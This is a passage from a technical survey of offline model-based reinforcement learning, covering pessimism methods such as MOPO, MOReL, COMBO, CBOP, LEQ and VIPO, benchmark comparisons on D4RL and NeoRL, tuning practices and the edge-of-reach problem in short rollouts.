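where ε*ᵤ*(π) is the discounted sum of *u* along π's rollouts. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate π by up to λε*ᵤ*, and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. If π is the behaviour policy, *u* should be small along its rollouts, so the learned policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. It can also match any better policy that stays where the model is reliable, even if that policy takes actions absent from the log. This is the main attraction over methods that keep the agent near its data.

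The guarantee breaks down with a neural network because nobody can check that *u* is an upper bound on the model's error where there are no data. In practice, MOPO uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues concede that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ as a setting for the user. A network learns to predict spread from the scatter of recorded outcomes. In the stairs example, its predicted spread is therefore as much an extrapolation as its prediction of a safe descent, and it can be small even when that prediction is wrong.

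MOReL uses a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. It sorts all pairs of state and action into known ones, where the model's total variation error is guaranteed to be at most α, and unknown ones. It then changes the model so that

$$\hat T_p(\cdot\,|\,s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a)\text{ is unknown}\\ \hat T(\cdot\,|\,s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

HALT is an extra state that the agent can never leave, and each step there gives a reward of −κ. To decide whether a state-action pair is unknown, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks, measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions, and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the four networks predict that the robot will be 0, 0.2, 1.5 and 2 metres above the lower floor after one step on the stairs. The largest distance is 2 metres, so with a threshold of 0.5 metres the stairs count as unknown.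 With κ at 1 and γ at 0.9, being in HALT is worth −10, and taking the stairs is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The robot therefore takes the lift, although the stairs are really worth 6.3.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that the return *J_p* in this altered model can exceed the true return only by a limited amount:

$$J_p(\pi)\;\leq\;J(\pi)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

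*R*max is the largest absolute reward, and *D* is the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of starting states. Both error terms shrink as the dataset grows. The remaining loss comes from pessimism and depends on how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. With γ at 0.9, an unknown action at step 50 has a weight of about 0.005, compared with 0.9 at step 1. Kidambi and colleagues also construct cases in which every offline algorithm loses almost as much, so no offline method could do much better in general.

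The theorem needs a detector that never classifies an unknown state-action pair as known. Disagreement between four networks can't guarantee this, since all four may make the same mistake. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which compares published papers with their code, reports that MOReL's code has no HALT state, uses a penalty significantly different from the one in the paper, and includes a minimum rollout length of four steps that the paper doesn't mention. MOReL's results may still be sound, but they are not direct evidence for the construction in the theorem.

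MOPO's gradual penalty is less strict than MOReL's, because the agent can cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar ground. MOReL's version is simpler to analyse and is still used. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout at an unknown pair and gives the agent 0 from then on, instead of a large negative reward. Whether 0 is a punishment depends on the task. If a robot loses a point at every step until it has delivered its parcels, ending the rollout early rewards it, and the analysis has to allow for this through the range of possible values.

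### Lowering values on generated data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, wanted the benefits of a pessimistic model without having to estimate its error. They took the CQL penalty from the previous section and applied it to rollouts. The critic minimises

$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim d_f}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\right)^2\right]$$

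where ρ is the distribution of states and actions in the rollouts, *D* is the dataset, and *d_f* is a mixture with a fraction *f* of real data. The bracket after β lowers the values of generated pairs and raises those of recorded ones. The other term is the ordinary training loss. If a table holds the Q-values, each round of training gives

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=\text{target}-\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

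with *d* as the frequency in the dataset.

Suppose taking the stairs makes up 20 per cent of the generated pairs and none of the recorded ones, and taking the lift makes up 10 per cent of the generated pairs and 30 per cent of the recorded ones. With *f* at one half, the stairs make up 10 per cent of the mixture and the lift 20 per cent. The fraction is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for the stairs and −0.2/0.2 = −1 for the lift. If the targets are 9 for the stairs and 5 for the lift, and β is 1, the new values are 7 and 6, and the robot still takes the stairs. If β is 2, they are 5 and 7, and the robot takes the lift.

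The formula gives the same penalty to every pair that never occurs in the log, provided that the same policy generates all the rollouts. For such a pair, *d* is 0 and *d_f* is (1 − *f*)ρ, so the penalty is β/(1 − *f*). COMBO therefore penalizes good and bad predictions about unrecorded actions equally. MOPO tries to distinguish them by estimating uncertainty, whereas COMBO doesn't use such an estimate and so isn't affected by errors in it.

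Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough β, the average Q-value over the starting states is no higher than the policy's true return. The bound applies only to the average, so single values may still be too high. They also show when COMBO is less pessimistic than CQL on recorded states, which is likely because it directs its penalty at the states that rollouts reach. A further theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the behaviour policy. Up to constant factors, the shortfall is at most

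$$\frac{\gamma f}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\text{sampling error})+\frac{\gamma(1-f)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\text{model error})-\frac{\beta\,C}{1-\gamma}$$

*C* is positive if the learned policy's rollouts differ more from the data than the behaviour policy's rollouts do. Using more real data gives more weight to the sampling error, and using more generated data gives more weight to the model error.

Several parts of this argument fail with neural networks. The update formula requires a separate value for each state-action pair, which a smooth network doesn't provide. The sampling error depends on how many times each state occurs in the data, which in continuous tasks is usually once. How large β must be depends on the model error, which nobody can measure offline. COMBO therefore doesn't quite escape the problem of estimating that error, which now affects the choice of β instead of *u*.

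A practical advantage of the method is that users can choose β without running anything in the real environment. Yu and colleagues try a few settings and keep the one with the lowest value for the bracketed term. They note that researchers commonly tuned earlier model-based methods on real test runs, which defeats the purpose of learning offline.

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) makes the model itself pessimistic. Its method, RAMBO, looks for the policy with the highest return in the worst model that still fits the data, $\max_\pi\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal{M}}J_{\hat T}(\pi)$. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains all models whose average squared distance from the best-fitting one, measured on the dataset, is at most ξ. If the true environment is in the set, the worst model's return is a lower bound on the true return. Earlier theoretical work had proved that this bound holds with high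 probability, and that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover. Finding the worst model exactly is impractical, so RAMBO alternates between improving the policy and changing the model to reduce the policy's value. If the current Q-value for the stairs is 6 and a safe descent is worth 9, the change to the model makes a safe descent less likely. The logged data limit such changes for recorded actions, but not for the stairs. An exact solution would therefore give every unrecorded action the worst possible outcome, and any useful generalisation has to come from the network's smoothness and from stopping short of the exact worst case. With a network, the set may not contain the true environment and the search may not find the worst model, so the lower bound is no longer guaranteed.

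### Replacing guesses with predicted rewards

The methods so far leave the form of the target alone, with one reward followed by a Q-value. *Model-based value expansion* uses the model to postpone the Q-value:

$$\hat R_h=\sum_{t=0}^{h}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t+\gamma^{h+1}\,Q(\hat s_{h+1},\hat a_{h+1})$$

The first reward and the state after it come from the log, and the model predicts the rest. When *h* is 0, this is the ordinary target. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every Q-value is 4 too high. This adds an error of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the ordinary target. When *h* is 2, the target contains three rewards before the Q-value, so the added error is only 0.729 × 4 ≈ 2.9.

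The effect over many rounds is greater. The previous section showed that a bias *b* in every round builds up to 99*b* when γ is 0.99. If each target contains ten rewards instead of one, each round passes on only 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, of the old error, and the total is

$$\frac{\gamma^{10}\,b}{1-\gamma^{10}}\approx 9.5\,b$$

This assumes a perfect model. If the model overestimates each of the nine predicted rewards by 0.1, that error builds up to about 9 in the same way. Value expansion replaces errors in the critic with errors in the model, and whether that helps depends on which is more accurate at the time.

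CBOP tries to settle this case by case. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, use an ensemble of models and an ensemble of critics. For each rollout length *h*, every combination of model and critic produces a target, and the algorithm computes the mean μ*ₕ* and the standard deviation σ*ₕ* of these. It treats the targets of different lengths as independent noisy measurements of one value and combines them by Bayes' rule:

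$$\mu=\frac{\sum_h \mu_h/\sigma_h^2}{\sum_h 1/\sigma_h^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{\sum_h 1/\sigma_h^2},\qquad \text{target}=\mu-\psi\,\sigma$$

Suppose that three rollout lengths give means of 12, 9 and 8, with standard deviations of 4, 2 and 4. The second gets two thirds of the weight and the others a sixth each, so μ is 9.3 and σ is 1.6. With ψ at 2, the target is about 6.1. Early in training, the critics' estimates differ widely and CBOP relies on long rollouts. As the critics improve, it shifts weight to shorter ones.

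Subtracting ψσ is essential, because longer targets alone don't prevent overestimation. STEVE, an older method, in effect uses only the mean μ. When Jeong and colleagues ran it offline, it failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of 18 datasets, and its values diverged in the example they plot.

No theorem guarantees that CBOP's target lies below the true value. The calculation concerns the value in the learned model, which Jeong and colleagues accept can differ from the value in the real environment. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a three-step target and a four-step target from the same model share most of their predictions and so tend to be wrong together. In the example, σ is smaller than any of the three standard deviations used to compute it, which would be justified only if the errors were independent. The assumption of bell-shaped errors is less of a problem, because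 the distribution of a sum of many rewards is often close to bell-shaped.

For three datasets from the one-legged Hopper task, Jeong and colleagues ran the trained policies and compared the true discounted returns with the predicted values. The average prediction was between 56 and 172 points too low, and even the smallest underestimate was 11 points. The method therefore avoided overestimation on these datasets, but its predictions were not accurate.

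Lower expectile Q-learning (LEQ), the method of Park and Lee, obtains its pessimism without computing an uncertainty. Each rollout of ten steps gives a return *G*, an average over targets of different lengths with fixed weights. An ordinary critic would settle at the mean of these returns. LEQ weights the error by its direction:

$$\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}\left(Q>G\right)\right|\,(Q-G)^2$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.1, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an equally large underestimate. Suppose half the rollouts from the landing return 10 and the other half return 0. The mean is 5, but the weighted loss is lowest at *Q* = 1, where 0.9 × 1 balances 0.1 × 9. LEQ trains the policy with the same weights, so training is aimed mostly at improving the rollouts that went worse than expected.

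This takes little compute and needs no separate estimate of the model's error, but it can't distinguish uncertainty about the environment from randomness in it. Even if the lift is known to break down half the time, the same data produce the same value of 1. And if every model in the ensemble wrongly predicts a return of 10, the value is 10. LEQ also applies its pessimism only to generated data. It uses the ordinary target on recorded transitions because these involve no model error, but that target still contains the Q-value of the policy's next action, so LEQ relies on the training on rollouts to keep that value down. Park and Lee prove that the policy's training loss approximates the lower expectile better than the plain Q-value does, but their proof doesn't bound the true return.

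### Checking the model against values learned from data

The log can also serve to check a model's long-run predictions, as well as its single steps. VIPO, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIPO*, computes the value of the behaviour policy twice. One estimate, *V_d*, comes from the recorded rewards and next states. The other, *V_m*, comes from the rewards and next states that the model predicts. If the model were right and the data plentiful, the two would agree, because a policy has only one true value in each state. VIPO adds their disagreement to the model's training loss:

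$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\hat T(s',r\,|\,s,a)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\left[\left(V_d(s)-V_m(s)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term rewards accurate one-step predictions. Suppose that *V_d* for the hall is 6 and *V_m* is 8, so the squared disagreement is 4. Training then lowers the probability that the model gives to higher-value outcomes, until the estimates are closer or the fit to the recorded steps becomes too poor. This could catch an error that one-step accuracy misses. For example, a model that places the robot one centimetre too far to the right at each step has a small one-step error, but after a few hundred steps it predicts that the robot is in the wrong office.

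The reference value *V_d* is also fairly trustworthy, for the same reason as behaviour value estimation in the previous section.

But the check covers only what the behaviour policy does. No robot in the log took the stairs, so neither estimate involves them, and a model can pass the test perfectly while wrongly predicting a safe descent. Errors can also cancel, so a model that overrates the lift and underrates the corridor may still give the right value for the hall. Agreement between the values is therefore necessary for a correct model but not sufficient. Any gain VIPO makes on unrecorded actions must come from the network generalising better after learning the recorded ones more accurately.

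Chen and colleagues prove that *V_d* is well defined and derive a formula for the gradient of the new loss, but neither result bounds the policy's return. The formula assumes exact values and the correct weighting of future states. The practical algorithm estimates both values with networks and samples states from the dataset, so it follows the gradient only approximately. VIPO improves the model rather than making it pessimistic, so it can be combined with a penalty. Chen and colleagues also test it in combination with MOPO.

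### The dispute over ensemble uncertainty

MOPO and MOReL depend on an ensemble to estimate where their learned model is wrong, but in the COMBO paper, Yu and colleagues found that MOPO's uncertainty estimate, the largest spread in the ensemble, predicted the model's true error poorly. They tested it on two tasks that require behavior that the dataset doesn't show. In one, the simulated runner HalfCheetah must jump, although the dataset only shows it running. In the other, a four-legged robot must run at an angle of 30 degrees, although the dataset only shows it running straight ahead. On each task, they fitted a straight line to predict the error from the estimate.

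This is a problem for MOPO, but the evidence is thin. It covers only two tasks and one way of measuring uncertainty, and leaves out the disagreement between networks that MOReL uses. A regression line also doesn't test what MOPO's guarantee requires, which is that *u* exceed the error everywhere. An estimate can meet that requirement while correlating badly with the error, or correlate well and still be too low in the places that matter. Yu and colleagues suggest only that the poor estimates might explain why the older methods did worse, and on the running task those methods came within 10% of COMBO's return.

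Later authors have mostly accepted the objection. Both Rigter et al. and Park and Lee cite it as a reason not to use uncertainty estimates. Park and Lee also tested it by replacing the lower expectile in LEQ with the penalty from MOBILE, another model-based method. This penalty lowers a value according to how much several critics disagree. With the replacement, the success rate summed over the mazes fell from 461.8 to 338.9.

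The published version of MOBILE scored 0 in every maze. Park and Lee rebuilt it with some of LEQ's technical refinements and reached a total of 14.0. They then kept the uncertainty penalty but reduced the weight of generated data in the critic's loss from 95 to 25 per cent, and the total rose to 213.0. Most of the original failure therefore came from training too much on model-generated data and too little on logged data, and had little to do with how MOBILE measured uncertainty.

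A failure of LEQ itself is more serious evidence against ensembles. In the medium-sized mazes, some neighboring corridors are separated only by a wall. Every model in the ensemble predicted that the robot could walk through the wall, and the policy planned its route through it. Because the models agree, a disagreement test such as MOReL's would not flag the wall as unknown. CBOP's standard deviation would also miss the part of the error that the models share, and a lower expectile of identical predictions is just the prediction. The models probably share errors because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the members of an ensemble learn from the same data by the same method and differ mainly in their starting weights. Two critics trained on one log have the same weakness, as the failure of double Q-learning offline suggested.

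The main evidence in favor of ensembles comes from CBOP. Jeong and colleagues kept the ensembles but used them to judge the uncertainty of whole targets instead of single predictions, and their value estimates stayed below the true returns in the three cases they checked. This shows that an ensemble can prevent overestimation on some tasks, but not that it identifies where its predictions are wrong, because subtracting a large enough amount everywhere would also produce low values. Penalties may likewise help for some reason other than measuring the model's error.

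*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a common framework in which MOPO's penalty, MOReL's altered model and COMBO's training method can be combined. Combining them may cover more kinds of error, but any combination that relies on the ensemble to detect errors would probably still fail in the example of the wall in the maze. COMBO's penalty doesn't rely on the ensemble in this way.

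### The reward in the guarantees

All of these guarantees concern the return under the reward in the data. The simulation lemma assumes that the model and the environment have the same reward function and differ only in their transitions. Kidambi and colleagues take the reward as known. When the reward must be learned, Yu and colleagues treat it as part of the next state, so *u* also covers errors in predicting it. Even then, the guarantees don't cover any difference between the coded reward and the intended one.

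An appendix to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this explicit by restating MOReL's guarantee for a dataset with an arbitrary reward label on each transition. The bound then applies to the return under those labels. For the delivery robot, it is a lower bound on the number of scans, which a policy can easily exceed by scanning the same parcel all afternoon. The MOPO and MOReL papers both mention this difficulty in their closing remarks on social impact, where Kidambi and colleagues call for scrutiny of how people design reward functions.

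A world model makes a bad reward easier to replace. For the jumping task, Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah running, computed a new reward for each recorded step, and trained a jumping policy without collecting any new data. The robot's designers could do the same with a reward for delivering parcels to the right person, if the log records who received them.

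## Benchmark comparisons on fixed datasets

The guarantees in the previous section rest on conditions that nobody can check for a neural network, so the case for a learned model depends largely on experiments. Many of these use two public collections of datasets, D4RL (2020) and NeoRL (2022). The data come from simulators, which serve as the real environment for these tasks, so researchers can run the trained policy in them and measure its actual return.

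### The tasks and the score

The most widely used part of D4RL has three simulated robots that must move forwards: HalfCheetah, Hopper and a two-legged walker called Walker2d. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compare methods on four datasets for each robot:

- *random*, a million steps of uniformly random actions;
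- *medium*, a million steps from a policy of middling skill;
- *medium-replay*, the 100,000 to 200,000 steps that an agent stored while it was learning to reach that level;
- *medium-expert*, two million steps, some from the medium policy and some from an expert.

NeoRL uses nearly the same robots as D4RL. Its datasets come from policies of low, medium and high skill. These policies vary their actions less than D4RL's do, so the data cover fewer alternative actions.

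Returns differ greatly in scale between robots, so researchers convert them to a normalised score:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

If a random policy earns 200 and the expert earns 4,200, a policy that earns 3,200 scores 75. A score of 100 means matching a particular reference expert. That expert isn't optimal in the locomotion tasks, and some methods score around 120.

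### Locomotion results

Ni and colleagues compare their method, NEUBAY, with published results for earlier methods. NEUBAY uses long rollouts and no deliberate pessimism. The table gives average scores, with a dash where their comparison has no average for a method.

| Method | Type | D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | AntMaze (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | model-free | 61.6 | 56.1 | – |
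| COMBO | model-based | 66.8 | 49.0 | 22.9 |
| MOPO | model-based | 70.3 | 28.5 | – |
| EDAC | model-free | 76.0 | 50.7 | – |
| LEQ | model-based | 76.9 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| CBOP | model-based | 79.3 | – | 0.0 |
| NEUBAY | model-based | 80.1 | 64.7 | 28.9 |
| VIPO | model-based | 83.6 | 73.3 | – |

EDAC, which extends the two-critic safeguard to a larger ensemble of critics, beats two of the model-based methods on D4RL and comes within 8 points of the best. A learned model therefore does not guarantee a better policy. The lead of the top three methods is also hard to attribute to the model, because the methods differ in many other ways. For example, training ranges from one million updates for LEQ to three million for MOPO and VIPO.

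The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On Hopper's medium data, NEUBAY scores 54.2 and MOPO 62.8, while EDAC and CBOP both exceed 100. On Walker2d's medium data, NEUBAY scores highest, at 106.4. No method in the comparison reaches 46 on any of the random datasets, presumably because a robot that moves at random never runs, so the log has no examples of running for a model to learn from.

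MOPO scores well above CQL on D4RL but far below it on NeoRL. NeoRL's narrower data may be partly responsible, but the D4RL score is also for a version of MOPO that later researchers retuned, while the NeoRL score comes from the paper that introduced NeoRL.

### Mazes and manipulation

The ranking changes again in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and receives a reward of 1 only on reaching the goal. LEQ averages 64.9 and NEUBAY 28.9. In the largest maze, LEQ scores about 59 and NEUBAY practically 0. CBOP is within a point of NEUBAY on D4RL locomotion but scores 0 on every maze dataset.

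Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's difficulties to narrow data, dynamics with a lot of physical contact, and sparse rewards. To produce the data, a planner chose waypoints and a trained controller moved the robot between them. The robot therefore kept to narrow corridors and avoided collisions, so the data contain few examples of it hitting a wall. This may well be why the models in Park and Lee's experiments predicted that the robot could walk through walls.

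Contact makes prediction harder because forces change abruptly when a robot's foot or side touches something. A millimetre can determine whether contact occurs, and a smooth network tends to blur the change in force. The walking robots in the locomotion tasks also touch the ground, but they earn a reward at every step, so a model that gets their positions slightly wrong may still rank a fast gait above a slow one. In a maze, one wrong prediction about a wall can make a dead end appear to be the shortest route.

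The reward in the mazes is also far away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.7 per cent, so a small error in the model or the critic can outweigh the benefit of the correct turn. Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raised the discount factor to 0.997 or 0.998 for the mazes. At 0.997, the same reward has a weight of 22 per cent.

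C-LAP learns a model of the recorded actions together with the world model, and restricts the policy to actions that are likely under it. It averages 69.7 on the four datasets from the small and medium mazes, compared with 67.6 for LEQ. World models can therefore be useful in mazes, at least if the policy stays close to recorded behaviour. However, C-LAP's results come from four training runs per dataset and vary widely between runs.

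LEQ and NEUBAY both receive the true rule for when an episode ends, which especially helps in the mazes. Reaching the goal there ends the episode, so the rule reveals where the reward is. Ni and colleagues left model-free methods out of their maze comparison for this reason. C-LAP instead learns from the data to predict when an episode ends.

Model-based methods do worse still in Adroit, a part of D4RL in which a robotic arm with 28 degrees of freedom handles a pen, a door and a hammer. Some of its datasets contain only 5,000 to 10,000 steps of human demonstrations. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, the model-free method ReBRAC has the best average score, 35.2, and the best model-based method averages 28.1. Plain imitation averages 21.5, slightly more than NEUBAY and well above MOPO's 13.5. When trained on human demonstrations of the pen task, the best model-based method scores 74.9 and NEUBAY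 scores 20.8, both below the recorded behaviour's 88.7.

### High scores and accurate values

A benchmark score measures the trained policy's return, not how accurately the agent's Q-values predicted it. A policy can score well even if its Q-values are inaccurate, because only errors that change the ranking of the actions affect the policy.

Jeong and colleagues compared the values that CBOP and CQL predicted with true discounted returns. On Hopper, CBOP's average prediction was further below the true return than CQL's, by 30 points on the medium-replay data and 35 points on the medium-expert data, yet CBOP scored higher on both.

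Alles and colleagues plotted value estimates beside scores for four Walker2d datasets: medium-replay, medium, medium-expert and expert. As a reference, they drew the average return in each dataset and an average maximum value estimate. C-LAP achieved high returns, and its values stayed close to the reference. They exceeded it on medium-replay, where the policy also outperformed the data. Alles and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

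- Without the constraint on the policy, returns collapsed and the values rose too high.
- Without the learned model of actions, returns were almost zero and the values far exceeded the reference.

These results suggest that a world model alone doesn't prevent overestimation, and that keeping the policy near the recorded actions can. They come from one robot and three training runs per dataset.

In the same plots, by contrast, the older methods MOPO and MOBILE had low value estimates, which Alles and colleagues attribute to the uncertainty penalties. They conclude that overestimation doesn't seem to explain these methods' poor performance. Pessimism can thus remove overestimation and still leave a policy that performs badly.

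Plots that compare Q-values with benchmark scores can reveal a large overestimate, but not a moderate one, because Q-values are discounted and scores are not. A robot that earns 3 points per step for 1,000 steps has a total return of 3,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, its Q-value at the start should be about 300. Testing calibration requires comparing Q-values with the policy's discounted return, which Jeong and colleagues computed.

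They did so for 3 of their 18 datasets. Alles and colleagues plotted values for 4 of the 16 D4RL datasets they used, but without a direct comparison in the same units. Ni and colleagues plotted Q-values beside scores for many of their tasks, but their main comparison, on 33 datasets, ranks the methods by score alone. If these papers are typical, researchers seldom measure the error that many of their methods are meant to correct.

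### Tuning on the real environment

The scores are also weaker evidence about offline learning because some settings were chosen by running the trained policies in the true environment. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset this way and reported the best result. Jeong and colleagues chose CBOP's degree of pessimism, ψ, in the same way, using 0.5 for some HalfCheetah datasets and 5 for Hopper's random data. Both papers describe this as common practice. Jeong and colleagues add that the field badly needs a standard protocol, and Ni and colleagues list choosing settings offline as future work.

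The published scores indicate what a method can achieve with the right settings. Users who have only logged data may do much worse, because they can't test different settings. A hospital, for example, could not try 15 versions of a treatment policy on its patients to find the best one. Estimating each version's return from the logged data would avoid these trials, but those estimates are open to the same errors as any other offline value estimate.

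Picking the best of several noisy results also inflates the reported score, just as picking the highest of several noisy Q-values does the value estimate. On D4RL locomotion, Ni and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings per dataset. If all 15 were equally good and the runs used for choosing were also the ones reported, the best average would exceed the true one by about 1.7 standard errors. NEUBAY's score of 106.4 on Walker2d's medium data has a standard deviation of 23 across six runs, so its standard error is about 9.4 and the inflation could be 16 points, more than its 11-point lead over the previous best method. The settings were surely not all equally good, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it could account for part of the lead. NEUBAY has the highest mean on 7 of the 33 datasets, and only 3 of those gains are statistically significant.

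### The moving baseline

Jeong and colleagues reported that CBOP outperformed MOPO by 116.4 per cent, but in the table above the advantage is about 13 per cent. The difference comes from MOPO's scores, which average 36.7 in their comparison and 70.3 in the table. CBOP's scores are identical in both, averaging 79.3 over the same 12 datasets.

The figures for MOPO vary even more widely across papers. These are its averages over the nine D4RL locomotion datasets that remain when the random ones are left out:

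| Origin of the scores | MOPO's average |
|---|---|
| Comparison by Jeong and colleagues | 42.1 |
| New runs by Alles and colleagues | 74.9 |
| Published scores quoted by Alles and colleagues | 81.5 |
| Published scores quoted by Ni and colleagues | 85.2 |

A newer version of the D4RL datasets and the retuning of MOPO probably explain most of the jump from the first row. Jeong and colleagues trained CBOP on version 2 of D4RL, but the MOPO scores they report appear to come from the original 2020 experiments, which would have used an earlier version. The higher published scores come from the 2023 paper that introduced MOBILE, for which MOPO was also retuned. Alles and colleagues used that paper's settings in their new runs where it provided them, so these figures can't separate the effect of the data from that of the tuning.

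The correction reverses a conclusion about learned models. In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, the model-free CQL averages 52.4 over the 12 datasets, while MOPO, which learns a model, averages 36.7. In the later comparison, MOPO is ahead of CQL by almost 9 points.

MOBILE's results in the mazes vary just as much. It averages 0 over the six datasets in the runs that Park and Lee reported and 28.9 with another group's tuning, matching NEUBAY's average. Researchers usually tune their own new method carefully but may reuse published scores for the methods they compare it with. Differences of a few points between published averages are therefore weak evidence that one way of using a model is better than another.

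### The coded reward as yardstick

Even a perfectly tuned and repeated comparison would measure only the coded reward, because the normalised score is a rescaled return, the sum of the same reward that the agent was trained to maximise.

Suppose a benchmark included the delivery robot. A random policy registers 2 scans per day, an expert who delivers parcels properly registers 40, and a policy that scans one parcel repeatedly registers 1,000. The last policy would score about 2,600 and rank first. People would be suspicious of a score that high, but a policy that delivered half its parcels and scanned the others twice might score close to 100 and go unnoticed.

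A method that ranks higher on these benchmarks earns more of the coded reward after training on a fixed dataset. If it improved by correcting overestimated values, it may also have become better at finding any loopholes in that reward. To detect this, researchers would need a separate measure of what the designers wanted, because the normalised score measures only the coded reward.

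## Experiments that alter the model or the rollout length

Benchmark averages compare methods that differ in many respects, so they can't settle why a method works. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the usual explanation for penalties on uncertain predictions, which is that pessimism stops policies from exploiting errors in the learned model. If this explanation is right, a perfect model should make pessimism unnecessary, but they found that it was still needed.

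### A perfect model

The experiment kept the shared procedure with its short rollouts and changed only the source of next states and rewards, which came from the benchmark's own simulator instead of the trained networks. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all base their penalties on the model's uncertainty. A deterministic simulator has none, so every penalty becomes zero and the three methods reduce to the same algorithm, which one set of runs could represent. Sims and colleagues compared these runs with MOBILE's scores under a learned model. The last column of the table is for RAVL, their own remedy.

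| D4RL dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalised methods, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
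| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

On five of the nine datasets, the score fell by 84 to 95 per cent. The abstract's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for the other four, since two of the HalfCheetah scores barely changed. Those two scores and their standard deviations are identical, so one of them may be a copying error. Sims and colleagues don't explain why HalfCheetah was less affected.

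Another experiment improved the model gradually by blending its predictions with the true outcomes on Walker2d's medium-expert data. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true outcomes, even with penalty weights from 1 to 200.

The result is less certain for MOReL than for the other two methods. Ni and colleagues note that MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps because its HALT state replaces the critic's value estimate in uncertain regions. With a perfect model and rollouts of that length, MOReL would be close to ordinary trial-and-error learning in the simulator, which doesn't collapse in this way.

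The failed runs contained no model errors, so the policies had nothing to exploit in the model, and the fault must have been in the value estimates.

### States that training never corrects

Suppose the delivery robot works along a corridor and can move one door per step. Its log covers doors 1 to 3, and the algorithm generates rollouts of two steps from the logged states. The rollout that gets furthest starts at door 3:

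door 3 (in the log) → door 4 → door 5 (rollout stops)

The critic then trains on these transitions:

| Generated transition | Value that training updates | Value in the target |
|---|---|---|
| door 3 → door 4 | door 3 | door 4 |
| door 4 → door 5 | door 4 | door 5 |
| none from door 5 | none | none |

Training uses the value of door 5 but never updates it directly. Suppose there are no parcels beyond door 3, so going further is worth 0, but the untrained network gives door 5 a value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving on from door 4 gets a value of 9, and moving on from door 3 gets 8.1. The policy now heads for door 5. In ordinary trial-and-error learning, the robot would then act at door 5 and find nothing there. Here every rollout stops when it reaches door 5, so generating more rollouts doesn't correct the value.

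Sims and colleagues call door 5 an *edge-of-reach* state. If rollouts are *k* steps long, some policy can reach such a state from the dataset's states in *k* steps, but no policy can reach it in fewer. They describe the resulting updates as "bootstrapping from the void". The overestimate may also grow beyond 10, because the network's values tend to move together and raising the value of door 4 may raise that of door 5. The feedback loop that Gulcehre and colleagues described for unrecorded actions can then drive the values up without limit.

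The problem with the stairs was an untried action in a familiar state. Rollouts largely solve that problem, because the current policy chooses their actions and training updates the values of those actions. But they create a similar problem for states such as door 5, which has no data on any action because no rollout continues from it.

The guarantees for MOPO and COMBO concern the policy that does best over full-length episodes in the model. They don't cover the practical algorithms, which cut the rollouts short and use the critic to estimate the return from the remaining steps.

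### Evidence that short rollouts are to blame

The runs with true dynamics show that values can explode without model errors, but they don't show whether model errors cause the explosion when the model is learned. Sims and colleagues therefore ran the unpenalised procedure with learned models and examined the rewards in the rollouts. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the Q-values rose above 10¹⁰. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward at every step adds up to 100 times its size, so the model would have had to predict rewards of about 10⁸ per step to justify such values. The average predicted reward was 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. In the two other tasks they checked, the average predicted rewards were 4.89 and 2.37, compared with 5.01 and 2.44 under the true dynamics.

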